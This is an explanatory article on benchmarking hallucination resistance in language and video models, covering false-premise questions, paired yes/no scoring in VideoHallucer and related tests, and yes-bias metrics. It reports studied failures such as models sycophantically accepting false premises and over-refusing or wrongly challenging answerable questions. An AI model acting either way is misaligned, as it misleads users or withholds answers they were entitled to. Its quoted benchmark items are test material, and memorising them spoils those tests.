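# Measuring hallucination resistance in language models without losing base task accuracy

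## What hallucination tests measure and why one score misleads

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to write replies, which are equally fluent whether they are right or wrong. Hallucination resistance is how reliably a model avoids such statements when a question invites them. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers.

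A hallucination benchmark often reports a single score, which can improve because the model has become better at spotting false content or because it declines more questions, including ones it used to get right. Telling these apart takes a second measurement, usually base accuracy, which is the share of answerable questions that the model answers correctly. A question is answerable if its premises are true and its answer exists.

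The definition of hallucination leaves open what a tester checks a statement against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then adopted it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) calls misrepresented source material an intrinsic hallucination and material from outside the source an extrinsic one. If a news article reports that a company's revenue fell short of analysts' expectations, a summary saying the company beat expectations contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary adding that the company is headquartered in Denver contains an extrinsic one if the article doesn't include that information.

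The Denver sentence may still be true. Whether a statement is true is a separate question from whether a document supports it, and automatic graders often confuse the two. A grader that flags every claim missing from a short reference answer will fail a correct reply for adding a true detail. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compared human and automatic labels on 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. For most combinations of grading model and answering model, the automatic labels agreed more with the human labels when the grader was told to judge factual correctness instead of support in the reference.

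An answer can be correct by one of the two standards and wrong by the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is true in the real world but contradicts the passage. They therefore want every benchmark to state what counts as true, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

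*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, counting only output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. By this definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. Under the broader definition it is hallucinating, because the statement is false. *HalluLens* makes the distinction because declining to answer prevents invented content but does not give the model knowledge it lacks, which is true under either definition.

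### Questions with a false premise

A false-premise question assumes something false or asks the model to confirm it. One example is "When did Zuckerberg start Google?", and replacing Google with Facebook gives an answerable counterpart. The example comes from FalseQA, a dataset built from such questions and presented in *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023). *Won't Get Fooled Again* uses a narrower definition, in which the question must take the falsehood for granted. That definition includes "How many eyes does the sun have?" but excludes "Does the sun have eyes?" The wider definition includes both, because a model that answers "yes" to the second has also asserted something false.

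Linguists call an assumption of this kind a presupposition. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) follows a 1978 argument by Kaplan that the adequate reply is to negate the presupposition, in this case by saying that Zuckerberg did not start Google. A model can also abstain (decline to answer). This gives six possible outcomes across the pair.

| Question | Outcome | Example of a reply | Effect |
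|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: "When did Zuckerberg start Facebook?" | Correct | 2004 | Counts toward base accuracy |
| | Wrong | 2007 | Hallucination |
| | Abstained | I don't know | No false statement, but no answer either |
| False-premise: "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" | Premise caught | He didn't; Larry Page and Sergey Brin did | The user learns of the mistake |
| | Premise accepted | 1998 | Hallucination |
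| | Abstained | I don't know | No false statement, but the mistake stands |

Answering "I don't know" is acceptable in the last row, because it keeps the model from inventing a history in response to the Google question, but it is a loss in the third row, where the user could have had the date that the Facebook question asks for. If the model cannot produce that date, abstaining is still better than guessing, but it does not improve base accuracy.

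Over-refusal means abstaining on a question the model could have answered, or wrongly correcting the question. If a question assumes that Zuckerberg started Facebook, a response denying this is an over-refusal and also a false statement.

Not every study separates the six outcomes. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, has a similar table with five cells because it counts refuting a question as a form of abstention. A model that explains the user's mistake therefore gets the same credit as one that only declines to answer. The survey does separate needed abstentions from needless ones, and it concludes that no single metric captures every aspect of performance. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly uses two metrics. The abstention rate is the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstains, and the over-abstention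 rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains.

### Two useless models with opposite scores

Suppose a test has 100 answerable questions and 100 questions with false premises. A model that replies "I don't know" to all 200 has a base accuracy of zero, but it gets a perfect score on a hallucination-only test, which asks just the false-premise questions and counts invented answers. A model that has every relevant fact but accepts every premise answers all 100 answerable questions correctly and hallucinates on the other 100.

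Pooling the questions into one score hides the difference between the models. If abstaining counts as right on a false-premise question, each model gets 100 of 200, or 50 percent. So does a model that abstains on a random half of each set and otherwise answers like the second model. The pooled score also depends on the mix of questions. If a quarter of them had false premises, the model that always refuses would score 25 percent and the one that always accepts would score 75, with no change in either model. Test designers face this problem in practice. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) found that a program that always abstained earned just under half marks on their benchmark. Joint accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gets both questions right, is zero for both the model that always refuses and the one that always accepts. The video benchmark VideoHallucer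 uses this scoring method.

Some real models come fairly close to the extremes. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices and found that it made up answers to 69.1 percent of 110 false-premise questions. The small sample makes this figure imprecise (the interval runs from 60 to 77 percent), but the comparison models' rates were all more than 40 points lower. The model refused only 0.7 percent of 150 answerable questions, so a test of over-refusal alone would have shown almost nothing wrong.

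HalluLens (Bang et al.) tested models from 2024 on answerable questions about facts in Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B declined 83 percent of the questions and got 48 percent of the rest wrong. The similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 85 percent of the questions it answered, so Llama looks far more resistant to hallucination by this measure. But Llama answered only 8.7 percent of all the questions correctly, compared with 12.7 percent for Qwen. Qwen also made many more errors, roughly 73 per hundred questions against Llama's 8. Which model is preferable depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Some tests, including a version of SimpleQA, make this explicit by deducting a stated number of points per error.

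*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested low confidence as a signal for when to abstain, using five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Confidence, measured from the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, was fairly good at separating correct from wrong answers but nearly useless for finding false premises in real users' questions. On that second task it scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, and the models answered unsound questions as fluently as sound ones. Instructing a model to check premises led to another form of over-refusal, in which it challenged true and false premises alike, with 57 percent false challenges.

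### Three reasons for a wrong answer

Even the full table of outcomes does not explain why a model went wrong, and the remedies depend on the reason.

A model can answer wrongly because it lacks the fact or despite having it. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated these two kinds of error in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They asked three small models each question six times in a neutral setting. If the right answer never appeared, they attributed the error to missing knowledge. If it appeared every time, they asked again in altered settings, which ranged from a mild request for factual answers to a prompt that opened with several false answers to other questions. In these settings, the models got 4 to 24 percent of the known facts wrong. Adding an instruction to be factual and precise corrected between 9 and 51 percent of those errors, depending on the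 model and setting, but only about 1 to 3 percent of the errors from missing knowledge. When a model lacks the knowledge, it has to consult an outside source or abstain.

When the largest models get a fact wrong, they have often stored it but failed to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have stored 95 to 98 percent of the tested facts. They still fail to recall 26 to 34 percent when they answer directly, and 11 to 12 percent when they reason first.

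In other cases the model can state the correct fact but still goes along with a question that assumes otherwise. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, and it replied that they are. When they asked whether tigers lay eggs, it correctly answered no. The same pattern appears in much newer models. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes conversations in which a user keeps relying on a false presupposition. Outside the conversation, two models had to choose between the false claim and its correction. They chose the correction more than 95 percent of the time, even for conversations in which they had accepted the false claim at the first turn. Choosing between two options is easier than producing the correct answer unaided, but guessing would be right only 50 percent of the time, so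 missing knowledge explains little of why the models accepted the false claims.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) rules out ignorance as the cause of wrong answers by keeping only the multiple-choice questions that a frontier model already answers correctly. The experiment then adds a claim in favor of a wrong option and counts how often the model switches. In one version, the user and an outside source each support a different wrong option, because a model might yield to any new text in the prompt and not just to the user's opinion.

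The remaining reason is that a model can answer from its language prior, the answer that text alone makes likely, instead of from the image, video or document it was given. Dogs have four legs, so a model may report four legs for a photograph that someone has edited to show five. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tests for this with altered images and separates wrong answers that match the usual expectation from all other errors. The expected answer accounted for a large part of the failures, and in several subject areas it remained common even when the model had the original image next to the altered one. Ordinary images don't reveal the problem because the expected answer is usually right for them, so a model can have high base accuracy while barely using the picture.

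### From missing answers to false premises

Mixing answerable and unanswerable questions became prominent with SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 benchmark by Rajpurkar and colleagues. In the original SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, every question had an answer in its accompanying paragraph, so a program could pick the most likely phrase without checking that it answered the question. SQuAD 2.0 added more than 50,000 questions that the paragraphs could not answer. Crowdworkers wrote them to resemble the answerable ones and made sure that each paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whales, without giving its name, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A careless reader asked for the treaty's name would give the name of the act.

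Most of these questions test for missing evidence rather than false premises. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) sorted 800 unanswerable questions in six languages by why they had no answer, and listed false premises as one type among several. CREPE (preprint 2022, conference 2023) focused on false premises. Yu and colleagues collected about 8,400 real questions from a Reddit forum and found that about a quarter contained a false presupposition. For those, a model had to identify the presupposition and write a correction, so abstaining was not enough.

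*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced SelfAware, a dataset of 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones on similar subjects. Matching the subjects proved a weak control, because Wagner later showed that a simple classifier could largely tell the two groups apart from the words in the questions alone. The same method worked poorly on CREPE, where both groups of questions came from the same forum.

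To deal with this problem, FalseQA had twenty annotators write 2,365 false-premise questions and then change each as little as possible to make its premise true. For instance, a request for software developed by Edison became a request for software developed by Bill Gates. In an early test of how resistance affects accuracy on ordinary questions, Hu and colleagues found that training models on these pairs taught them to object to false premises but made their answers to ordinary questions considerably worse. With the full training set, mixing ordinary questions back in recovered most of the loss.

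FalseQA is still in use. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) balances the dataset's two halves and reports both how many unanswerable questions a model refuses and how many of its refusals are justified. But Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) observe in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* that research on false premises still mostly measures performance on false-premise questions and often ignores performance on normal ones.

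## VideoHallucer: a true and a false question about the same video

*VideoHallucer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, June 2024) presents a benchmark for models that answer questions about videos. It contains 1,800 yes/no questions about 948 videos, arranged in pairs that are scored together. The "basic" question in each pair describes something the video shows, so the right answer is "yes". The "hallucinated" question changes a detail so that the right answer is "no". In the terms used so far, the basic question is answerable and the hallucinated question is its false-premise counterpart.

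Joint accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly. Wang and colleagues chose this measure so that a model could not get better at rejecting false content by losing the ability to recognize what is there. A model that answers "no" to every question scores zero. But several of the models they tested lost a good deal of basic accuracy while their joint accuracy rose.

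### What came from POPE

The yes/no format comes from POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a test for models that read images. Before POPE, researchers usually asked a model for a caption and counted the objects it mentioned that were not in the picture. The result depended heavily on the wording of the request. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the early open model LLaVA for "a short caption", and 33 percent of its captions contained an invented object. When they asked for "a brief description", 63 percent did.

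POPE instead uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?", with six for each of 500 images, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. In the easiest version, the absent objects are chosen at random. In a harder version they are the most common objects in the image collection, and in the hardest they are the ones that most often appear alongside the objects in the image, such as a chair when there is a dining table. The accuracy of InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, fell from 89 percent in the easiest version to 74 percent in the hardest.

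POPE scores each question separately, so a model that always answers "yes" gets half of them right. MultiModal-GPT did this in the two harder versions and got an F1 score, the main metric, of 66.7. F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right, here 0.5) with recall (the share of present objects the model confirms, here 1), which gives 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.667. A reader who sees only the F1 score could think the model has moderate ability.

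Li and colleagues also argued that POPE is more stable than caption counting, because LLaVA's F1 score barely changed across four wordings of the question. But the scores were all between 66.7 and 68.7, about what a model would score by always answering "yes", and LLaVA said "yes" to at least 95 percent of the questions. Some of the stability therefore came from LLaVA giving the same answer whatever the wording. Li and colleagues did publish the share of "yes" answers next to the scores, so readers can see the problem.

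VideoHallucer kept the yes/no format, the equal numbers of true and false questions, and POPE's question template for objects. Its new feature was pairing each false question with a true one and scoring the two together.

### How a pair is built

VideoHallucer has five settings with 200 pairs of questions each. For the setting on time, Wang and colleagues used a dataset in which people had marked when each event in a video begins and ends. They picked two events, the first ending well before the second began, and put them into a template. If a man washes a car and then dries it, the basic question could ask whether the washing happens earlier than the drying, and the hallucinated question whether it happens later. In other pairs the basic question asks whether the drying happens later than the washing, so a model can't infer the answer from the word "later". The remaining pairs in this setting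 ask whether an event comes at the beginning or the end of the video, or which of two events lasts longer.

| Setting | What makes the hallucinated question false | Joint accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and relations | An annotator replaces an object or relation, for example with a similar-looking object | 52.0 |
| Time | The order, position or relative length of events is reversed | 18.5 |
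| Details | An annotator uses a difference between the video and a very similar one | 53.5 |
| Outside facts, true | The step or fact is correct in the real world but absent from the video | 16.5 |
| Outside facts, false | An annotator adds something that is wrong in the real world too | 48.5 |

The last two settings use the same 200 basic questions, which is why 1,000 pairs need only 1,800 questions.

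The setting with true outside facts tests whether models can tell if a video supports a statement, regardless of whether the statement is true. Wang and colleagues took instructional videos, cut out the last step, and asked whether, based on the video, one should carry out that step. If the missing step in a recipe is to add salt, "yes" may be good cooking advice, but nothing in the edited video supports it. The models did very badly on these questions. Most were better at judging truth, which Wang and colleagues tested by asking whether summaries of course lectures were factually correct.

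Models can answer some pairs correctly without using the whole video. LLaVA-1.5, which takes only still images, was given just the middle frame of each video and still reached 61.5 percent joint accuracy on objects and relations. Of the six video models in that comparison, only GPT-4o did better. A model may also use general knowledge rather than the video to reject a false claim about facts outside it. Unlike the text benchmark KG-FPQ, VideoHallucer doesn't test a model's knowledge of such facts beforehand.

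Every question ends with an instruction to answer "yes" or "no", so a model that replies "I don't know" to both questions gets both wrong.

### The range of joint accuracy

Let b be the accuracy on basic questions, h the accuracy on hallucinated questions, and j the joint accuracy, all as shares between 0 and 1. A hit needs both answers, so j cannot be larger than b or h. There is also a lower limit. The model fails the basic question in a share 1 − b of the pairs and the hallucinated question in a share 1 − h. Even if these failures never fall on the same pair, they spoil only (1 − b) + (1 − h) of the pairs, and the rest are hits. This gives

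max(0, b + h − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(b, h)

For GPT-4o, with b = 0.751 and h = 0.742, joint accuracy had to lie between 49.3 and 74.2 percent. It was 53.3 percent.

A model that always says "yes" has b = 1 and h = 0, so j is 0. A model that ignores the video and says "yes" at random with probability p gets the basic question right with probability p and the hallucinated one with probability 1 − p. Its expected joint accuracy is p(1 − p), which is at most 25 percent, at p = 0.5. With a yes-bias of p = 0.9, it is 9 percent. If each question were scored separately and half the correct answers were "yes", all of these models would average 50 percent.

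Real models can also score below 25 percent without strongly favoring "yes" or "no". *EmotionHallucer* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same scoring for questions about emotions. On the part of the test without audio, the 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA got 50.3 percent of the basic questions and 59.5 percent of the hallucinated ones right. If its errors had been independent, joint accuracy would have been about 30 percent. It was 10.3 percent, barely above the lower limit of 9.8. The model must have given the same answer to both questions in nearly nine out of ten pairs, sometimes "yes" twice and sometimes "no" twice. The separate accuracies don't show how poorly it distinguished the true question from the false one.

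### Two measures of yes-bias

VideoHallucer also reports two measures of yes-bias, taken from HallusionBench, an image benchmark that changes the picture instead of the question. The Yes Percentage Difference compares how often the model says "yes" with how often it should:

("yes" answers given − questions whose right answer is "yes") / all questions

The False Positive Ratio looks only at errors:

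wrong "yes" answers / all wrong answers

An unbiased model has a difference near 0 and a ratio near 0.5. A model biased toward answering "yes" has a positive difference and a ratio closer to 1.

On a balanced set, both measures follow from b and h. With n pairs, a model that always replies "yes" or "no" gives nb correct "yes" answers and n(1 − h) wrong ones. The right number is n, and there are 2n questions, so the difference is

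(nb + n(1 − h) − n) / 2n = (b − h) / 2

The wrong answers number n(1 − b) + n(1 − h), and n(1 − h) of them are "yes", so the ratio is

(1 − h) / (2 − b − h)

The results in *EmotionHallucer* fit these formulas. For the model Emotion-LLaMA, with b = 0.729 and h = 0.335, the formulas give 0.20 and 0.71, which are the published values. The results in *VideoHallucer* fit less exactly: for the model Video-LLaVA, the formulas give 0.37 and 0.94, while the published values are 0.36 and 0.91.

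The mismatches are largest for models with low accuracy on both kinds of question. Valley2 answered 44.4 percent of basic questions and 11.5 percent of hallucinated questions correctly. A model that ignored the video but always replied "yes" or "no" would have accuracies adding up to about 100 percent. Valley2's add up to about 56, so many of its replies were probably neither. In such cases the published measures contain some extra information, because they count "yes" answers directly. Otherwise they only show whether a model favors "yes" or "no", and they aren't further evidence beyond b and h.

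They also miss the kind of failure LLaVA-34B had. Its difference was −0.05 and its ratio was 0.45, so it was nearly unbiased by both measures.

### Does pairing protect basic accuracy?

Wang and colleagues tested open models and two commercial ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Three people also answered the questions, in shuffled order so that paired questions were not consecutive.

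| Model (2024) | Basic | Hallucinated | Joint | b + h − 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoChatGPT | 92.8 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Video-LLaVA | 95.1 | 20.3 | 17.8 | 15.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO | 62.5 | 60.9 | 32.0 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.6 | 42.3 | 37.8 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 74.2 | 53.3 | 49.3 |
| Humans | 90.0 | 88.8 | 85.0 | 78.8 |

The last column shows the lower limit described above, in percentage points. If every reply is "yes" or "no", it is also the gap between how often a model answers "yes" to true questions and how often it answers "yes" to false ones. A model that ignores the video has a gap of about zero, whichever answer it gives more often.

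On basic scores alone, VideoChatGPT and Video-LLaVA would rank ahead of the human participants. VideoChatGPT's gap of 3.2 points means it answered "yes" to false questions almost as often as to true ones.

Wang and colleagues say that the paired design is meant to ensure that gains against hallucination do not detract from a model's original abilities. Their results suggest that it can't ensure this. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO's basic accuracy was 32.6 points lower than Video-LLaVA's, yet its joint accuracy was 14.2 points higher. Video-LLaVA's h was so low that its joint accuracy could not exceed 20.3 percent, however many basic questions it answered correctly. A model that gives up basic accuracy for a higher h raises that limit. More generally, if errors on the two questions are independent, j equals b × h. For a fixed sum of b and h, this product is largest when they are equal, so joint accuracy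 depends on the balance between them as well as on ability.

Not all of the 32.6 points are lost ability, because Video-LLaVA also said "yes" to most of the false questions, which means much of its basic accuracy came from yes-bias. Measured by the gap, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO was somewhat better at telling true from false, at 23.4 points against Video-LLaVA's 15.4. Wang and colleagues credit the improvement to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor preferred answers over rejected ones. The two had similar tuning data but are different models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of DPO.

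The better model for a user depends partly on how often their questions contain something false. About a quarter of the Reddit questions in CREPE did. With that mix, Video-LLaVA would answer 76 percent of questions correctly and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO 62 percent. But a program that always answers "yes" would get 75 percent, so little of Video-LLaVA's advantage comes from using the video.

A study that uses paired questions needs to report all three accuracies, because no single one is enough. Basic accuracy shows how much accuracy users lose on sound questions, hallucinated accuracy shows how well the model resists false content, and joint accuracy shows how often it answers both questions correctly for the same video.

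### Self-PEP: asking the model to explain itself

Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce hallucinations through prompting alone, using a method called Self-PEP ("predict, explain, predict"). The model first describes the video and uses that description to answer the question. It then explains its answer, checks the facts in the explanation, and answers again.

Joint accuracy rose for eight of the eleven models and fell for three, with an average gain of 5.4 points. The detailed results, averaged over the five settings, show how accuracy changed on each question in the pair.

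| Model | Basic, before → after | Hallucinated, before → after | Joint, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.6 → 66.0 | 42.3 → 75.3 | 37.8 → 52.0 |
| MiniGPT4-Video | 79.4 → 78.3 | 28.6 → 42.0 | 22.3 → 30.5 |
| PLLaVA | 75.1 → 65.2 | 55.5 → 60.6 | 38.1 → 31.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO | 62.5 → 45.8 | 60.9 → 73.7 | 32.0 → 26.1 |

All four models would have improved on a test with only false questions. However, PLLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO became more likely to reject false questions but got so many more true ones wrong that their joint accuracy fell. Wang and colleagues paired the questions to catch this kind of trade-off.

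Gemini 1.5 Pro's joint accuracy rose by 14.2 points, but its basic accuracy fell by 17.6, a loss that a table with only the joint score would hide. The model did make real progress, since the gap between true and false questions grew from 26 to 41 points. But it would have answered questions about things that were in the video wrongly about twice as often as before. MiniGPT4-Video came closest to improving without losing basic accuracy, gaining 13 points on hallucinated questions and losing one point on basic ones.

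Self-PEP can also increase yes-bias. With Self-PEP, VideoLaVIT, one of the three models that got worse, answered every basic question about time correctly, but only 0.5 percent of the hallucinated ones. Its joint accuracy on questions about time fell from 25.5 to 0.5 percent.

### Scores from 2026

Researchers still use VideoHallucer, mostly with small open models. In *Beneath the Scores*, Gong, Sun and Liu (2026) tested five systems on a version with two added settings and 1,200 pairs in total.

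| Model | Basic | Hallucinated | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.6 | 68.8 | 49.6 |
| VideoMind-7B | 76.3 | 64.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.4 | 64.3 | 46.6 |
| Video-R1 | 81.1 | 55.5 | 42.6 |
| EVA | 88.3 | 45.8 | 39.1 |

Ranking the systems by basic accuracy gives the exact reverse of ranking them by joint accuracy. EVA, an agent that chooses which parts of a video to watch, has the best basic score and the worst joint score. Video-R1 builds on Qwen2.5-VL and adds training for step-by-step reasoning. It answers more basic questions correctly than Qwen2.5-VL-7B but scores 13 points lower on hallucinated ones.

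The added settings make these totals hard to compare with those from 2024. For three of the systems, Gong and colleagues also give results by setting, so their scores can be averaged over the original five. By that average, VideoMind reaches 52.7 percent joint accuracy, about the same as GPT-4o in 2024, and EVA reaches 42.6. These scores are all far below the human score of 85. They are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which are much larger than these systems.

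Of the original five settings, the one with true outside facts remains the hardest for all three systems, with joint accuracies of 27.5 percent for VideoMind, 17 percent for EVA and 12 percent for Video-R1. On questions about time, EVA got 95 percent of the basic questions right but only 43 percent of the hallucinated ones, for a joint accuracy of 42 percent. If all its replies were "yes" or "no", it agreed with two opposite statements about the same video in more than half of the pairs.

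Not every recent model has a yes-bias. In *MultiToP* (2026), Qwen3-VL-4B has a joint accuracy of 47.7 percent, a Yes Percentage Difference of −0.09 and a False Positive Ratio of 0.34, so most of its errors are wrong "no" answers. A method that encourages more "no" answers would probably make such a model worse.

The scores can also depend on how the tester feeds the video to the model. When Gong and colleagues raised the number of frames per video from 16 to 64, Video-R1's joint accuracy dropped from 42.6 to 29.2 percent. On objects and relations, the model got only 4.5 percent of the basic questions and 5 percent of the hallucinated questions right. The two figures add up to less than 10 percent, so the model had probably stopped giving usable yes/no answers in most cases. A table with only the joint score would make this look like a sharp rise in hallucination.

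Studies of methods to reduce hallucination differ in how much of this they report. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy for its Qwen models only on the hallucinated questions, on the grounds that these test the rejection of false content more directly. A model that always answers "no" would score 100 percent on these questions. The study also reports results on MVBench, a test of general video understanding, which could reveal such a model. *Enhancing Video Representations with Spatiotemporal-Semantic Residual to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2026) reports joint accuracy and both bias measures. It also checks general video understanding on separate tests, where scores rose, in some cases only slightly.

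VideoHallucer's basic questions measure base accuracy only narrowly, so a separate test is useful. The right answer to all of them is "yes", so yes-bias inflates the result, and the model never has to produce its own answer or choose among several. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) compares several methods on Video-MME, a general test with 2,700 multiple-choice questions. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 1,400 correctly without any of these methods and 1,227 with one called MotionCD, a loss of more than six percentage points. The study's own method raised the number slightly, to 1,417, so a loss of this size is not inevitable.

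### EmotionHallucer and ELV-Halluc

EmotionHallucer kept VideoHallucer's paired format, its rule for hits and both bias measures, and applied them to 2,742 new questions covering text, images, audio and video. For some questions, which need no image or recording, Xing and colleagues took statements from a textbook on the psychology of emotion and wrote a false version of each. These questions test knowledge of the world instead of faithfulness to a source. The other questions are about what someone in a text, picture or recording feels, how strongly, and what the evidence is.

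On the part without audio, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the main models compared, with 81.3 percent on basic questions, 67.0 on hallucinated ones and 51.6 jointly. GPT-4o reached 41.0 jointly. Most models did better on textbook knowledge than on perceiving emotions.

Xing and colleagues also adapted Self-PEP by having the model first collect relevant clues and knowledge about emotions. They report an average gain of 9.9 points for three models on the perception questions. Emotion-LLaMA gained the most, rising from 9.7 to 26.0 percent joint accuracy, but its basic accuracy fell from 77.3 to 46.4 percent while its hallucinated accuracy rose from 22.0 to 62.9 percent. Random guessing would give 25 percent joint accuracy, so most of this gain could come from replacing a strong bias toward "yes" with more even guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash's joint accuracy rose from 33.4 to 37.8 percent, while its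 basic accuracy fell by about five points.

*ELV-Halluc* changes the pairs themselves. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built it for longer videos with several separate events, such as news broadcasts. They were interested in what they call semantic aggregation hallucination, where a model recognizes what is in individual frames but combines it into a false account of an event.

To isolate errors about when a detail appears, *ELV-Halluc* (2026) pairs each true caption with two false versions. One true caption in its supplement describes a news anchor reporting on measles in front of a screen showing a vaccine box. In the "in-video" false version, the screen shows the flags of the United States and Ukraine, which appear elsewhere in the broadcast. In the "out-video" version, it shows a COVID-19 test, which does not appear in the video. A model that detects the flags but misplaces them in time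 may accept the first false caption and reject the second.

Each false caption forms a pair with the true one, and again both answers must be right. This gives two joint accuracies, from which Lu and colleagues calculate the SAH ratio, written out in *EVA* (2026), the paper that introduced the agent of that name:

SAH ratio = (out-video accuracy − in-video accuracy) / (1 − in-video accuracy)

A higher ratio means details from the same video mislead the model more than details from outside it. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gong and colleagues found an average accuracy of 14.2 percent and a difference of 4.5 points between the two kinds of pair. In-video accuracy was therefore about 12 percent, and the ratio is 0.045 / 0.88, or 5.1 percent.

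These accuracies are low because many models cannot distinguish the true caption from the false one and give both the same answer, which lowered the worst score to 1 percent. Across a set of recent open models, accuracy on *ELV-Halluc* had a rank correlation of 0.93 with scores on Video-MME, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation for the SAH ratio was only 0.10. Joint accuracy on this test thus mostly reflects general video understanding, while the ratio measures something more specific.

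But a model that gives the same answer to every question has zero accuracy on both kinds of pair, and so a ratio of zero, which looks like complete resistance. *EVA* reports that its agent has the highest accuracy of all the models it compares on ELV-Halluc, with a ratio of 5 percent. When Gong and colleagues ran the agent themselves, they measured an accuracy of 0.6 percent and a ratio of −0.5 percent. They write that the score alone does not show whether the model or the metric failed.

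## HallusionBench: the same question with altered images

HallusionBench asks the same question about different versions of an image, altered so that the correct answer changes. A model that answers from its language prior gives the same reply each time and gets at least one version wrong. VideoHallucer instead pairs two different questions about the same video, so general knowledge is sometimes enough to answer both.

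*HALLUSIONBENCH* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,129 yes/no questions and 346 figures. The figures include 165 originals from the internet and 181 versions edited by hand, for example by swapping two states on a map, lengthening a line or reversing a sequence of frames. Some questions make no sense without a picture, such as whether two circles are the same size. For these, the benchmark compares the model's answers on the original and edited figures. Other questions have answers that a model might already know, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, and the model also gets these without a picture.

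### A question about population

One question is whether China is the most populous country, with India second and the USA third. With no image, the answer in the key is "yes". Guan and colleagues then asked the same question with a chart that ranks the UK first, followed by China and the USA, which makes the correct answer "no". OpenAI's GPT-4V and the open model LLaVA-1.5 both answered "yes" both times. LLaVA-1.5 also described the chart as having China at the top.

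The question is ambiguous about whether the answer should come from the chart or the real world. Other pairs avoid this by adding "on the map" or "according to the chart" to the version with an image, but then the two questions are no longer identical. The no-image answer is also out of date, since India overtook China in population in 2023.

A model may also say that it doesn't know. GPT-4 grades each reply as correct, incorrect or unclear, and an unclear reply counts as correct if the question came without an image and as incorrect if it came with one. Guan and colleagues chose this rule to measure hallucination rather than knowledge. When they asked, without an image, whether Hong Kong was the leading importer of gold, silverware and jewelry in 2018, GPT-4V replied that one would need to check trade statistics, which counts as correct. LLaVA-1.5 said yes and gave a figure of $157.4 billion,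 which counts as incorrect. GPT-4V also named Hong Kong when it was given a chart with Switzerland in first place.

Only 178 of the questions come without an image, so a model that always says "I don't know" scores 15.8 percent. But within those 178, the scoring rule doesn't distinguish necessary abstention from over-refusal, so a model that knows Texas is larger than New Mexico loses no points for answering "I don't know."

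### Three scores and the effect of group size

HallusionBench has three main scores:

- Accuracy per question is the share of all answers that are correct.
- Accuracy per figure is the share of figures for which the model answers every question correctly.
- Accuracy across images is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every version, including the one without an image if there is one.

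Of the three scores, the one across images is closest to joint accuracy in VideoHallucer, and only it exposes a language prior. Suppose a test asks the same two questions about an original picture and an edited one, and the edit changes both answers. A model that gives the usual answers regardless of the picture gets both questions right on the original and both wrong on the edited version. It scores 50 percent per question, 50 percent per figure and zero across images.

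Grouped scores also depend on group size. If a model gets each answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all k answers in a group right with probability p^k.

| Answers that must all be right | Random yes/no guesses | A model that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 41% |

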